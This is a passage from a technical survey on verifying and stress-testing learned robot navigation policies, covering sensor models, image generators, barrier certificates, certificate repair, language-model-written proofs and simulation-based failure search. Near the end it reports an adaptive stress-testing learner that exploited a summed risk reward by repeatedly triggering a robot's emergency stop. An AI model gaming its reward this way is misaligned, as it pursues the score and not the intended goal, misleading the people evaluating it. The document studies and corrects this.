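They trained a network on the real scans from 2019 to predict which beams a surface would deflect from a given position. The model sets those beams to the maximum range, and a second network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the scan before it reaches the controller. Verisig proved that the car with the denoiser gets through the turn when starting anywhere in the same 20 cm range.

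The proof had 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each, or 2.8 years of computing time in total. In 2019, a proof of a similar requirement for the same controller with perfect beams took less than four days. Part of the increase arises because the verifier has to consider both a normal and a deflected reading whenever the prediction for a beam is uncertain.

The proof also depends on the accuracy of the reflection model, which classified every beam correctly in 87 percent of the scans. A larger version reached 100 percent, but Waite and colleagues needed a model small enough for Verisig to handle. They measured both figures on the scans used for training, so accuracy in another hallway could be lower.

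Another approach leaves out the sensor model and measures the error in the robot's perception. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for a racing car whose state is estimated from LiDAR by a network. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound on new ones. Suppose a tester makes 99 runs, notes the largest error in each and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. With 95 percent probability, the largest error in another run drawn the same way is no greater than the 95th value. The verifier then allows for any error up to that size at every step.

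The method computes separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because a single bound for the whole track would be too loose if the estimates were poor in only a few places. The number of beams no longer affects the verifier, but the guarantee becomes statistical. In this study, a conventional controller steers the car using the estimates. The method needs a quantity whose true value is known, such as the car's position, so it doesn't directly cover a policy that turns readings straight into commands.

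### Replacing the camera with an image generator

No short formula gives the value of each pixel in a camera image, because that value depends on the colour, texture and lighting of everything in view. Setting a range for each pixel does not work either, because most images within those ranges would not show any real scene.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to generate the controller's input images. In their example, the controller steers an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s, using a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centreline is visible. They trained it on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator.

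Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives one larger network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A verifier can treat this network like a policy that takes position as an input. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and traced which cells could lead to which. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it it starts, if its initial heading is reasonably straight. If that heading is within 10° of straight, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 s and stays there.

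The two additional numbers have no physical meaning, so the verifier must consider every combination of them at every step. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their generator, which they call a deterministic world model, produces exactly one image for each state. Its training penalizes differences in the controller's commands as well as in the pixels, which favors accuracy in the parts of the image that affect driving.

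On four tasks, this made the bounds on how well the system met its requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an older kind of generator. In the task closest to robot navigation, a simulated car must brake behind a stopped vehicle without hitting it or stopping too far away. The verifier had 800 s to examine starts with different distances, speeds and braking strengths, and it classified 44 percent of them as definitely safe or unsafe. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the image generator and the controller rather than the car's motion.

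### What a proof about generated images is worth

A proof of this kind shows that the robot is safe if the camera delivers only images that the generator can produce. Whether the real camera does so has to be measured. Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image. Most were close matches, and in the worst case the runway edge was slightly shifted. But a controller may react strongly to a small difference in pixels, so a close match does not guarantee the same command. The comparison also does not cover scenes missing from the training images, such as a wet runway or a person walking across it.

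Geng and colleagues compared the generated images with the original ones, as well as the runs each produced. In the braking task, the runs differed by 4.45 percent of the state range on average. The original images came from a driving simulator, not a physical camera. If the two runs provably never differed by more than 10 cm, a proof that the robot keeps 20 cm of clearance with generated images would also rule out collisions with the original ones. Geng and colleagues leave proving such a bound to future work and state that their guarantees apply only to the system with generated images.

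Their tighter bounds also have a drawback, because a generator with one image per state cannot represent two lighting conditions at the same position. The proof therefore doesn't cover shadows or cloudy days unless brightness is part of the state. Waite and colleagues did something similar on a toy problem in which an underpowered car drives up a hill using 20-by-30-pixel images of itself. Separate networks blurred the generated images or changed their contrast, and the proof covered a range of each. The proof for blur was split into 2,057 pieces, each of which took more than 17 hours.

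In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) model images geometrically instead of using a learned generator. They divide the image into objects, describe how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes, and compute guaranteed bounds for every pixel. The bounds hold for every image the description allows, so the proof has no gap between generated and actual images, but the description of the scene must be exact. The method works for the flat drawings in standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, whereas a view of a real corridor changes with perspective, and objects come out from behind one another.

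### How large a camera policy can be

The controllers that Geng and colleagues verified have about 37,000 learned parameters. They receive a single greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, and the proofs cover 20 steps, which is 2 s in the braking task.

A somewhat larger network has already proved difficult to verify, even in a much simpler check. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters for the JetBot, a small wheeled robot that follows a track of toy road plates. The network finds the centre of the track in an image of 112 by 112 pixels. They tried to prove only that its output barely changes when the pixels of one image change slightly, and did not include the robot's motion.

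Bukhari and colleagues ran four verifiers through a common interface. Three returned errors, some because the tools did not support the network's layer types, and one returned "unknown". A fifth tool computed bounds on the track centre. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on the network's normalized scale, the bounds ran from column 9 to column 107, and when each could change by 0.01, they covered the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues attribute the width of these bounds to the network's sensitivity, but over-approximation by the tool could also explain it.

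The number of parameters is therefore not the only obstacle. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN handled only single decisions by the far larger image classifier. To verify a journey, the verifier must cover all the images the robot could see from a set of positions, and repeat this after every command.

Navigation models built on large vision-language models can also follow written instructions, but they typically have billions of parameters. One with 7 billion would be almost 190,000 times as large as the controllers in the 2025 proofs, and none of the whole-journey methods described here can handle a model anywhere near that size. Such models usually take colour images, and many also use earlier frames, which the verifier would have to include in the state.

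## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

Most of the whole-journey proofs so far cover only a few seconds of driving, because the verifier computes the set of states the robot could be in after each command, and these sets keep growing. A barrier certificate avoids this step-by-step calculation by using a function B that assigns a number to every state. B is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If no command can take the robot from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0, the robot stays safe however long it drives.

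### Three conditions

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for a system that moves in time steps. Let f(x) be the state that follows x after one command from the policy, and let λ be a constant between 0 and 1.

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
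3. B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe.

By condition 1, every run starts with B(x) ≤ 0. Now suppose B(x) ≤ 0 at some step. By condition 2 the state is not unsafe, so condition 3 applies, and the next value of B is at most λB(x), which is also zero or negative. So B never becomes positive, and the robot never enters an unsafe state, however many steps it takes.

For an example, take a robot that drives straight at a wall and slows down on the way. It starts between 1 and 1.3 m from the wall and must never come closer than 0.2 m. Every 0.2 s the policy sets the speed to

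v = 0.5(d − 0.3)

where d is the distance in metres. At 1.3 m the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, at 0.3 m it would stand still, and any closer it would reverse. One command changes the distance from d to d − 0.2v, which equals 0.9d + 0.03.

The function B(d) = 0.25 − d meets all three conditions. Its value is between −1.05 and −0.75 at the start and above 0.05 at distances below 0.2 m. After one command its value is 0.22 − 0.9d, which is 0.005 less than 0.9B(d) = 0.225 − 0.9d, so condition 3 holds for λ = 0.9. The robot therefore never comes closer than 0.25 m.

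The conditions cover only the moments when a new command begins. That is enough here because the robot moves at constant speed between commands and can't move towards the wall and back again before the next one. If the robot curves past a thin post, the proof needs either an extra argument or a version of condition 3 that limits B's rate of change at every instant.

Finding B is the difficult part. The function 0.5 − d also has the right signs at the start and near the wall, but it fails condition 3. At 0.5 m its value is 0, and one command later the robot is at 0.48 m, where the value is 0.02. The policy is still safe, so a failed candidate does not show that the policy is unsafe.

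### Adding arrival

These three conditions do not require the robot to reach its goal. To show that it does, the engineer needs another function, V, which is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount ε with every command until the robot is in the goal. Since V can't fall below zero, the robot arrives after at most V₀/ε commands, where V₀ is the value of V at the start.

Suppose the goal in the example is to get within 0.4 m of the wall, and let V be the distance from the 0.3 m mark. Each command shrinks V by 10 percent, which is more than 0.01 outside the goal because V is more than 0.1 there. A robot that starts at 1.3 m has V = 1, so it needs at most 100 commands, or 20 s. Using the 10 percent rate directly lowers this limit to 22 commands, or 4.4 s. B and V together prove the reach-avoid property.

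V has to fall even while a robot moves away from the goal to drive around a wide box, so the straight-line distance to the goal would not work as V there. The length of the remaining route would work, but it depends on the map.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) pair the two functions for teams of robots in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. Their V is a Lyapunov function, the standard tool in control theory for showing that a system settles at a point. V must shrink exponentially, as in the example.

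A guarantee of arrival can also shorten the safety proof. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) consider policies that are certain to enter a small obstacle-free region by a known time and stay there. If the predicted motion is free of collisions up to that time, the robot is safe forever. They tested the idea on a robot arm. They also show that some common ways of deflecting a motion around an obstacle leave the robot stuck in front of it after a head-on approach. A barrier alone would miss this failure because the stuck robot is safe, but no V can decrease where the robot is stuck.

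### When the motion is noisy

Suppose random wheel slip shifts the robot at every step, usually a little but in rare cases a lot. If the robot stays near a wall forever, it will eventually hit the wall, so no certificate can rule out a collision. It is more useful to ask how likely the robot is to reach its goal before it hits anything.

A certificate can cover unlimited time by using supermartingales, which are random quantities, such as a gambler's money in a casino, whose expected next value is never higher than the current one. A gambler who arrives with 1 euro and can't borrow has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding 10 euros. If the chance were higher, they could stop at 10 euros and leave with more than 1 euro on average. This bound is an instance of Ville's inequality.

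Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare several certificates built on this idea. One of them, the additive reach-avoid supermartingale, is a function V that meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Until the robot reaches the goal, the expected value of V falls by at least ε with each command. This only has to hold where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

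The probability that the robot reaches the goal without a collision is then at least p. If V is at least 10 on every obstacle, p is 90 percent. Proving 99.9 percent requires V to be at least 1,000 on every obstacle.

The remaining 10 percent is only the part that this certificate can't rule out, not a collision rate, and a better certificate may shrink it. Using other conditions from their comparison, Cao and colleagues proved different success probabilities for the same test system, which had two state variables. They proved 15 percent with polynomials of degree 8, 50 percent with degree 10 and 65 percent with degree 16.

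The bound also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it and follows a known distribution. A floor that is wet for the whole trip breaks this assumption. The four conditions above also require a region that the system can never leave, whatever the noise. Cao and colleagues point out that many systems have no such region.

*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) lets the certificate change over time for journeys with a step limit. The certificate directly estimates the probability of success. It may miss its condition by a small amount at each step, and the verifier subtracts the sum of these errors from the certificate's starting value. With a starting value of 0.95 and an error of 0.0005 in each of 100 steps, the proved probability of success is at least 90 percent.

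### Letting a network propose the certificate

When the motion equations are polynomials, an optimizer can search for a polynomial certificate directly. It tries to write each condition as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. A ReLU policy is not a polynomial, and neither are the sine and cosine in the unicycle model, so both would first need approximations. For learned policies, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate:

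1. Train the certificate network on sampled states, with a penalty for every violated condition.
2. Let a verifier search the whole state region for a violation.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and train again. Some methods adjust the policy as well.
4. If a sound verifier proves that no violation exists, the certificate is valid.

In the wall example, training might produce 0.5 − d. The verifier would return a state such as d = 0.5 m, and the next round of training would move the boundary closer to the wall.

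Poor training can't produce a false proof, because a certificate is accepted only if it passes the verifier's check. But the loop of training and checking may never finish. Cao and colleagues ran it for up to ten rounds, using certificate networks with two layers of four or eight neurons each. It failed on two of their three test systems, although both have only two state variables and polynomial certificates had succeeded on them. Larger networks or more rounds might have worked.

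### Gaps between the checked points

A simple verifier evaluates the conditions at grid points and covers the states in between using a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change. If a condition holds at a grid point with a margin, it also holds at nearby states, up to the distance at which the function could have changed by that margin.

In the wall example the margin is 0.005. The speed changes by 0.5 m/s per metre of distance, so a verifier that adds up the separate limits calculates that B after the command changes by at most 1.1 per metre. The term 0.9B(d) changes by 0.9 per metre. By these limits, the difference between the two could change by up to 2 per metre, so the margin covers only 2.5 mm on either side of a grid point, and checking the range from 0.2 to 1.3 m takes 220 points. The two changes actually cancel exactly, so one point would have been enough.

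With four state variables instead of one, the same spacing takes 220⁴ points, or about 2.3 billion. The constants are also usually looser for networks. Lv and colleagues multiply limits for the certificate's layers, the policy and the motion model, and each factor adds some slack.

In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) show that the pieces may have to be very small even with bound propagation, which is usually tighter. They placed small boxes at random in a region with four coordinates. The verifier could certify 35.1 percent of the boxes with a side length of 0.1 and 99.6 percent of those with a side length of 0.00125. Filling the region would take roughly 100 trillion of the smaller boxes, so their result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

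### Proving the permitted commands first

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid learning a certificate. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a safety rule that someone has already proved:

1. Engineers describe which commands are permitted in each state. They then prove, in a logic for programs that control continuous motion, that any controller that keeps to these commands is safe for unlimited time.
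2. A tool turns the proved rule into a formula that tells whether a given command is permitted in a given state.
3. A network verifier searches the states covered by the proof for one in which the network gives a forbidden command. If there is none, the network inherits the guarantee.

Only the last step involves the network, and it checks individual decisions. The proof in the logic already covers the robot's motion, including the time between commands.

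The running example is a car that follows another in one lane. The proof shows that the gap stays at least v²/(2b), where v is the closing speed and b the braking strength. This is the same braking distance as in the static safety rule of Mitsch and colleagues. For example, a robot that moves towards a wall at 0.5 m/s and can brake at up to 1 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop, so it is still safe when it is 15 cm away. If it gets a new command every 0.1 s and coasts for one period, only 10 cm remain, which is too short to stop, so coasting is forbidden. Braking at about 0.48 m/s² or harder leaves enough room, and the verifier must show that the network brakes at least that hard in this state.

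Ordinary network verifiers can't take such a query because of the v² term. Teuber and colleagues' tool N³V encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. It then tests any counterexamples against the exact formula. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

In the car-following task, the analysis took 47 to 300 s for networks with 128 or 256 ReLUs. The larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3 percent of its inputs, and some of these commands led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds of this training, N³V proved the network safe for trips of any length, except in a tiny region right behind the front car, where an emergency brake would have to take over. They also tried tools that predict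 the motion step by step, on 0.009 percent of the states that N³V covered. Only one of these tools could prove safety, and only for 0.1 s of motion.

The largest networks, with 270 ReLUs each, advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. For intruders in level flight, N³V proved two of the eight networks safe and found unsafe advice in the other six. The times ranged from 17 minutes to five and a half hours. In a third study, a network steering a Zeppelin in gusty wind performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space.

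None of the experiments involves a steered ground robot. The closest is car following, but the network there only controls acceleration along a line. Mitsch and colleagues' proofs for ground robots would be an obvious starting point, because they hold for any controller that respects the distance condition. But that condition uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a policy with seven LiDAR beams does not always receive. VerSAILLE's proofs here also cover only safety, not reaching the goal.

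### Repairing a certificate when an obstacle appears

Suppose someone leaves a pallet in a warehouse where a robot has a valid certificate. B is probably negative at the pallet's position, so condition 2 fails and the proof no longer holds. Retraining the policy and the certificate for the whole warehouse would be slow, so Lv and colleagues repair only the part around the new obstacle.

Their program draws a box around the obstacle, by default five times as wide as the obstacle, and keeps the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, it looks for a new certificate in up to three stages. It first adjusts only the last layer of an existing certificate network, which is quick because it is a linear program. If that fails, it also adapts the policy inside the box, and as a last resort it retrains both the policy and the certificate there. Finally, it checks that whenever the robot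 enters or leaves the box, the certificate value after the step is at most λ times the value before it, so that the proof carries over from one certificate to the other.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles one after another to each of four benchmarks, and all 20 repairs succeeded.

| What the repair changed | Repairs | Total time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the certificate | 15 | 11 to 86 s |
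| Last layer and the local policy | 3 | 50 to 68 s |
| Local certificate and policy, retrained | 2 | 322 and 932 s |

The paper reports that repair times average tens of seconds. The median is 29 s, but two slow repairs raise the mean to 99 s. Each was the first repair on its benchmark, and later repairs could reuse the result.

Retraining everything failed to finish within two hours in 17 of the 20 cases. In the other three, the repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining (26, 22 and 3.5 times). After five obstacles were added, the repaired policies earned 16.2 percent less reward than the original policies had earned without the obstacles.

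The repair is worthwhile when the new obstacle stays in place. On one benchmark with three new obstacles, the repairs took 96 s in total, whereas a shield that checked every command used 573 s of computing time over 200 runs and intervened 1,354 times. But during the repair the robot has no valid certificate, so it would have to wait or keep well away from the obstacle.

The benchmarks include a pendulum and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car moves back and forth in a valley, but none involves a robot steering around obstacles on a floor. Lv and colleagues also assume that the obstacle's position is known, and they do not address errors in perception or in the motion model.

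### Certificates that transfer to new maps

Even with fast repairs, a certificate written in the coordinates of one building cannot be used in another. Bhave and Khound therefore describe the robot's state relative to a single obstacle. They train one barrier in these coordinates and evaluate it once for every obstacle on the map.

This only works if the relative coordinates contain enough information to predict how they will change. Distance alone does not, because a robot 1 m from a post may be driving towards it or away from it. For a unicycle and a round post, it is enough to add the angle β from the robot's heading to the post:

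ρ′ = −v cos β

β′ = (v sin β)/ρ − ω

Here ρ is the distance to the post's centre. The robot's position in the building does not appear, so a condition proved for all relevant ρ and β holds for a post of that size anywhere. Bhave and Khound prove a general theorem of this kind, which also allows for missing information as long as the barrier condition holds for every value the missing part could have.

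The tests covered three systems: a point that can accelerate in any direction, an aircraft in a vertical plane, and a quadrotor. Each system made 288 runs from rest on 24 maps not used in development. No run collided, and at least 97 percent reached the goal. The controller also simulated each command before using it and braked if necessary, so the barrier was not solely responsible for the lack of collisions. Without that check, 5 of 576 quadrotor runs collided. For the accelerating point, a hand-designed barrier was just as safe and less cautious.

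The result that transfers here is also weaker than a certificate for a policy. Bhave and Khound use a control barrier function, which serves as an onboard filter and shows that some safe command exists, but not that a learned policy would choose it. With several obstacles, one command has to satisfy all the conditions, and they assume that such a command exists. Their obstacles are stationary spheres.

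Zhou and colleagues transfer certificates from small teams of robots to larger teams with the same local structure, which reduces training but does not help with a new floor plan.

Only some certificates are therefore tied to one map. A safety rule based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, like the one behind VerSAILLE's car-following proof, does not depend on a map and applies wherever the robot can measure that distance. A proof that the robot reaches its goal does depend on the map, because V has to decrease along every detour, and the detours depend on where the walls are.

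### Proofs written by AI systems

A certificate is hard to find but comparatively easy to check. This suits language models, because a wrong suggestion wastes only computing time. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write the certificate, and an automatic solver or the proof assistant Lean checks it. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, such as driving robots.

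Lean accepts a proof only if a small core program, the kernel, confirms every step. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) introduces an open-source control theory library for Lean, so people writing such proofs don't have to start from basic definitions. The kernel can also recheck a proof automatically whenever the system changes, for instance after an engineer corrects the robot's braking strength.

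For a learned policy, the proof must also cover the network, including all its weights. VerSAILLE suggests having a language model write the proof about the permitted commands and a network verifier check that the policy issues only those commands. People still have to check that the theorem describes the actual robot. If the theorem is about a robot that brakes at 1 m/s², but the real one brakes at half that rate on a wet floor, the robot can hit a wall even though Lean accepts the proof.

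## Searching for collisions in simulation

The journey proofs that included a LiDAR could handle about 40 beams. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained policies that receive three successive scans of 1,200 distances each, far too many for those methods. Engineers can still run such a policy in a simulator and look for journeys that end in a collision. They first choose what may vary between runs and how to score each run, then pick a search method.

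### What varies between runs

A scenario assigns a value to each parameter the tester varies. For a wheeled robot, these parameters usually include the obstacle layout, the start and goal, the people nearby, errors in the sensor readings, the delay before a command takes effect, and the friction of the floor. Each parameter needs a realistic range. A search that fixes the delay at zero, for example, can't find collisions caused by late reactions.

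The layout is the hardest part to vary because no single number describes it. Jestel and colleagues used four map generators. The first scatters obstacles over an open floor, the second builds mazes, and the third connects random points with passages. The fourth, Wave Function Collapse (WFC), assembles tiles under rules about which tiles may be adjacent, and can produce warehouses or caverns. The worlds are 10 to 20 m wide, with gaps of roughly 0.5 to 1.25 m, and the robot measures 32 by 24 cm.

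Testers must also choose whether simulated pedestrians make room for the robot. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) reports that two existing planners, ORCA and BRNE, succeeded less often when pedestrians did not react, because both rely on people to help avoid a collision. Tests in which pedestrians always make room would miss this weakness.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

If the simulator reports only "collision" or "no collision", a thousand safe runs give a search no hint about where to look next. Signal temporal logic (STL) solves this by turning a requirement into a number. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, an STL formula combines comparisons, such as "the clearance is at least zero", with words like "and", "always" and "eventually", each of the last two over a stated time interval. Its robustness is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates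 it. The size of the number is the margin:

- For a comparison μ ≥ c, the robustness is μ − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and has 4 s to come within 0.3 m of the point (2.2, 0). A post at (1, 0), enlarged by the robot's outline, forms a disc of radius 0.3 m. The requirement is that the clearance is always at least zero and the robot eventually reaches the goal region. All lengths in the table are in metres.

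| Time | Position | Clearance from the disc | 0.3 minus distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (0, 0) | 0.70 | −1.90 |
| 1 s | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.28 | −1.43 |
| 2 s | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.10 | −0.96 |
| 3 s | (1.5, 0.3) | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| 4 s | (2.0, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The "always" part is 0.10, the smallest clearance, and the "eventually" part is 0.08, the largest value in the last column. Because the two parts are joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller value, 0.08, and the run passes. With a deadline of 3 s, the "eventually" part would be −0.46, and the run would fail by 46 cm.

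In this run the arrival margin is smaller than the clearance, so a search that lowers the score would first push the robot away from its goal rather than towards the post. A tester looking for collisions should therefore score only the clearance. The simulator must also measure the clearance often enough to catch brief drops. If the robot moves in straight lines between the listed positions, its clearance falls to 9 cm shortly before the 2 s mark, but the table does not include this drop.

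### Random sampling

The simplest search draws every parameter at random from its range, runs the policy, records the score and repeats. Jestel and colleagues did this with 1,000 maps from each generator. They trained one kind of policy on each of the four generators and a fifth kind on all four, with three training runs per kind. The table gives average success rates, with the average collision rate over all maps in the last column. All values are percentages.

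| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | WFC | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 8.7 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 12.2 |
| WFC | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 6.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 2.2 |

A tester who used only sparse maps would have seen the first policy collide in 0.5 percent of runs, but it collided in 96.7 percent of runs in mazes. The policy trained on all four generators failed in mazes mostly by running out of time. When Jestel and colleagues also gave such a policy directions along a route from a conventional planner, its average success rate rose from 90.2 to 98.9 percent.

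Random sampling is easy to run in parallel, but even 1,000 runs will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

### ROVER: scoring a TurtleBot3 policy

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, applied STL scores to sampled runs of a TurtleBot3 policy without looking inside the network. Like the one in the ROBOTIS tutorial, the policy drives at constant speed and picks one of five turning rates. It receives 24 LiDAR readings over the front half-circle, plus the direction and distance of the goal. After 500 training episodes in a simulated arena 5 m square, they scored its runs from the centre to random goals against three rules:

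1. **No sharp turns.** If the turning rate exceeds 0.2, it must fall to 0.2 or less within 50 time steps and stay there for at least 5.
2. **Timed completion.** The robot must reach the goal within 800 steps.
3. **No lingering.** If the robot comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must be at least 0.5 m away again within 50 steps.

The policy often broke each of the three rules. The designers then added a small penalty for abrupt changes in turning, raised the penalty for being near obstacles, and trained for a few hundred more episodes.

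| Rule | Runs that passed, before | After | Worst score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Timed completion | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| No lingering | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

The worst score for the third rule was −0.22, meaning that in that run the robot got no further than 0.28 m from an obstacle in the time allowed. The pass rates don't show that this worst case is almost the same as before retraining.

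After retraining, the robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 runs. The other 13 ended in a timeout or a collision. None of the three rules forbids touching an obstacle, so a tester would have to add one that does to distinguish between these two outcomes. Sakano and colleagues describe the first policy as under-trained, and they did not compare the retrained policy with one trained longer under the old reward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra episodes.

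They report an average gain of 43.8 percentage points across six rules, three of which come from a racing game. That average counts the gain on the sharp-turn rule as 53 points, but the measured gain is 27. Using the measured gain lowers the average to 39.5.

ROVER evaluates the runs the tester supplies and does not search for worse ones. The methods below use each run's score to choose the next run.

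### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps the most promising test cases, changes them slightly at random, and keeps the changed versions that do better. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, used one to disturb the camera images of a LeoRover, a small robot whose network turns images into steering commands:

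1. Group recorded images by appearance and by the robot's motion, and take one image from each group.
2. Calculate which pixels influence the steering most, and add up the results for all these images in one map.
3. Pick a stored noise pattern at random and add, remove, move or resize one circular spot, favouring the influential areas.
4. Apply the new pattern to every image, and measure how much the steering changes and how many pixels the pattern covers.
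5. Discard the pattern if a stored one is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Otherwise store it and remove any patterns that it beats in this way. Return to step 3.

The search then tests the stored patterns in full simulated drives, because a large change in one steering command does not always lead to a failure. The guided search had a median success rate of 70 percent in provoking failures, compared with 54 percent for an unguided search. Optimizing for several images at once accounted for part of the gain, and the map of influential pixels accounted for more of it. On the physical rover, 95 percent of the tested patterns that had caused a failure in simulation did so again. But the simulation had predicted only 67 percent of the physical failures, so a pattern that caused no failure in simulation could still cause one on the rover.

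Other programs evolve the obstacle layout. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) extends such a method from drones to four-legged robots. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), a program called RIGAA adds scenarios generated by a trained network to the evolutionary search, which made it converge faster than its predecessor, AmbieGen, on both a robot and a road vehicle. It revealed more failures than AmbieGen only on the vehicle.

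### Bayesian search

If each simulation takes minutes, a tester can afford only a few hundred, and it pays to think harder about each one. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes the procedure for cars:

1. Run a few scenarios and record how critical each one was, for example by the time left before a collision.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of untried scenarios and how uncertain each prediction is.
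3. Draw one random curve that is consistent with the model, and simulate the scenario where that curve is most critical.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the only parameter is when a pedestrian steps into the robot's path. Runs with this time set to 1, 2 and 3 s give clearances of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 m. Most curves through these points are lowest near 2 s, so the next run will probably be there. Some fall again after 3 s, where there is no data, so the search occasionally includes a run in that region too.

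*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) saves more time by combining simulators. Fast, crude ones narrow down the dangerous settings, and the most realistic one runs only a limited number of tests. These methods suit problems with a handful of parameters, such as speeds and delays. A floor plan with 50 obstacles has 100 position coordinates, and a Gaussian process needs far more runs to learn anything useful about that many parameters.

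### Adaptive stress testing

The methods above usually fix a scenario before the run starts. In adaptive stress testing, a second learner chooses a disturbance at every step, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next move. The policy under test stays fixed while the second learner trains to make it fail. The second learner's reward at each step is the natural logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Training therefore favors the most likely failures. A collision that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 100 reduces the total reward by 4.6, while one that needs ten independent sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 10, reduces it by 23.

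In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search, and needed less computation. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tried a related method on a factory robot. Its controller is conventional rather than learned, but the test treats it as a black box, so the same procedure works for a learned policy:

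1. The robot and a simulated worker start on crossing paths, face to face, or with the robot behind the worker.
2. At each step, the learner sets the worker's walking speed (up to 1.5 m/s) and turning rate.
3. The robot reacts, and the simulator calculates a risk score. A collision scores 100 to 200 points, depending on the speeds. Otherwise, the score is e^(−d) while the robot moves, where d is the distance between them in metres, and zero while it stands still.
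4. The run ends with a collision that counts as the robot's fault, at the goal, or after 30 s. The learner then adjusts its behaviour to raise the score.

Each test had up to 20,000 runs. The learner found more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one case it exploited a gap between the areas covered by the robot's laser scanners, a real design flaw.

An earlier version of the reward added up the risk score over the whole run, and the learner exploited this. The worker stepped in front of the robot, waited for the emergency stop, moved away so that the robot restarted, and repeated this. At 0.5 m from a moving robot, the worker earns 0.61 points per step. With ten steps a second and no discounting, 21 s at that rate earns more than the 125 points for a collision with both speeds at half their maximum. Huck and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the highest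 risk score in each run, which also reduced the computing time by 19 to 61 percent.

Unlike in true adaptive stress testing, the reward does not account for how probable the worker's behaviour is. So the collisions found are possible, but some may require the worker to walk in a way that few people would.

### Generating failures

A search that returns one failing run leaves open how many other ways there are to fail. Generative models try to produce the whole range. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of disturbances:

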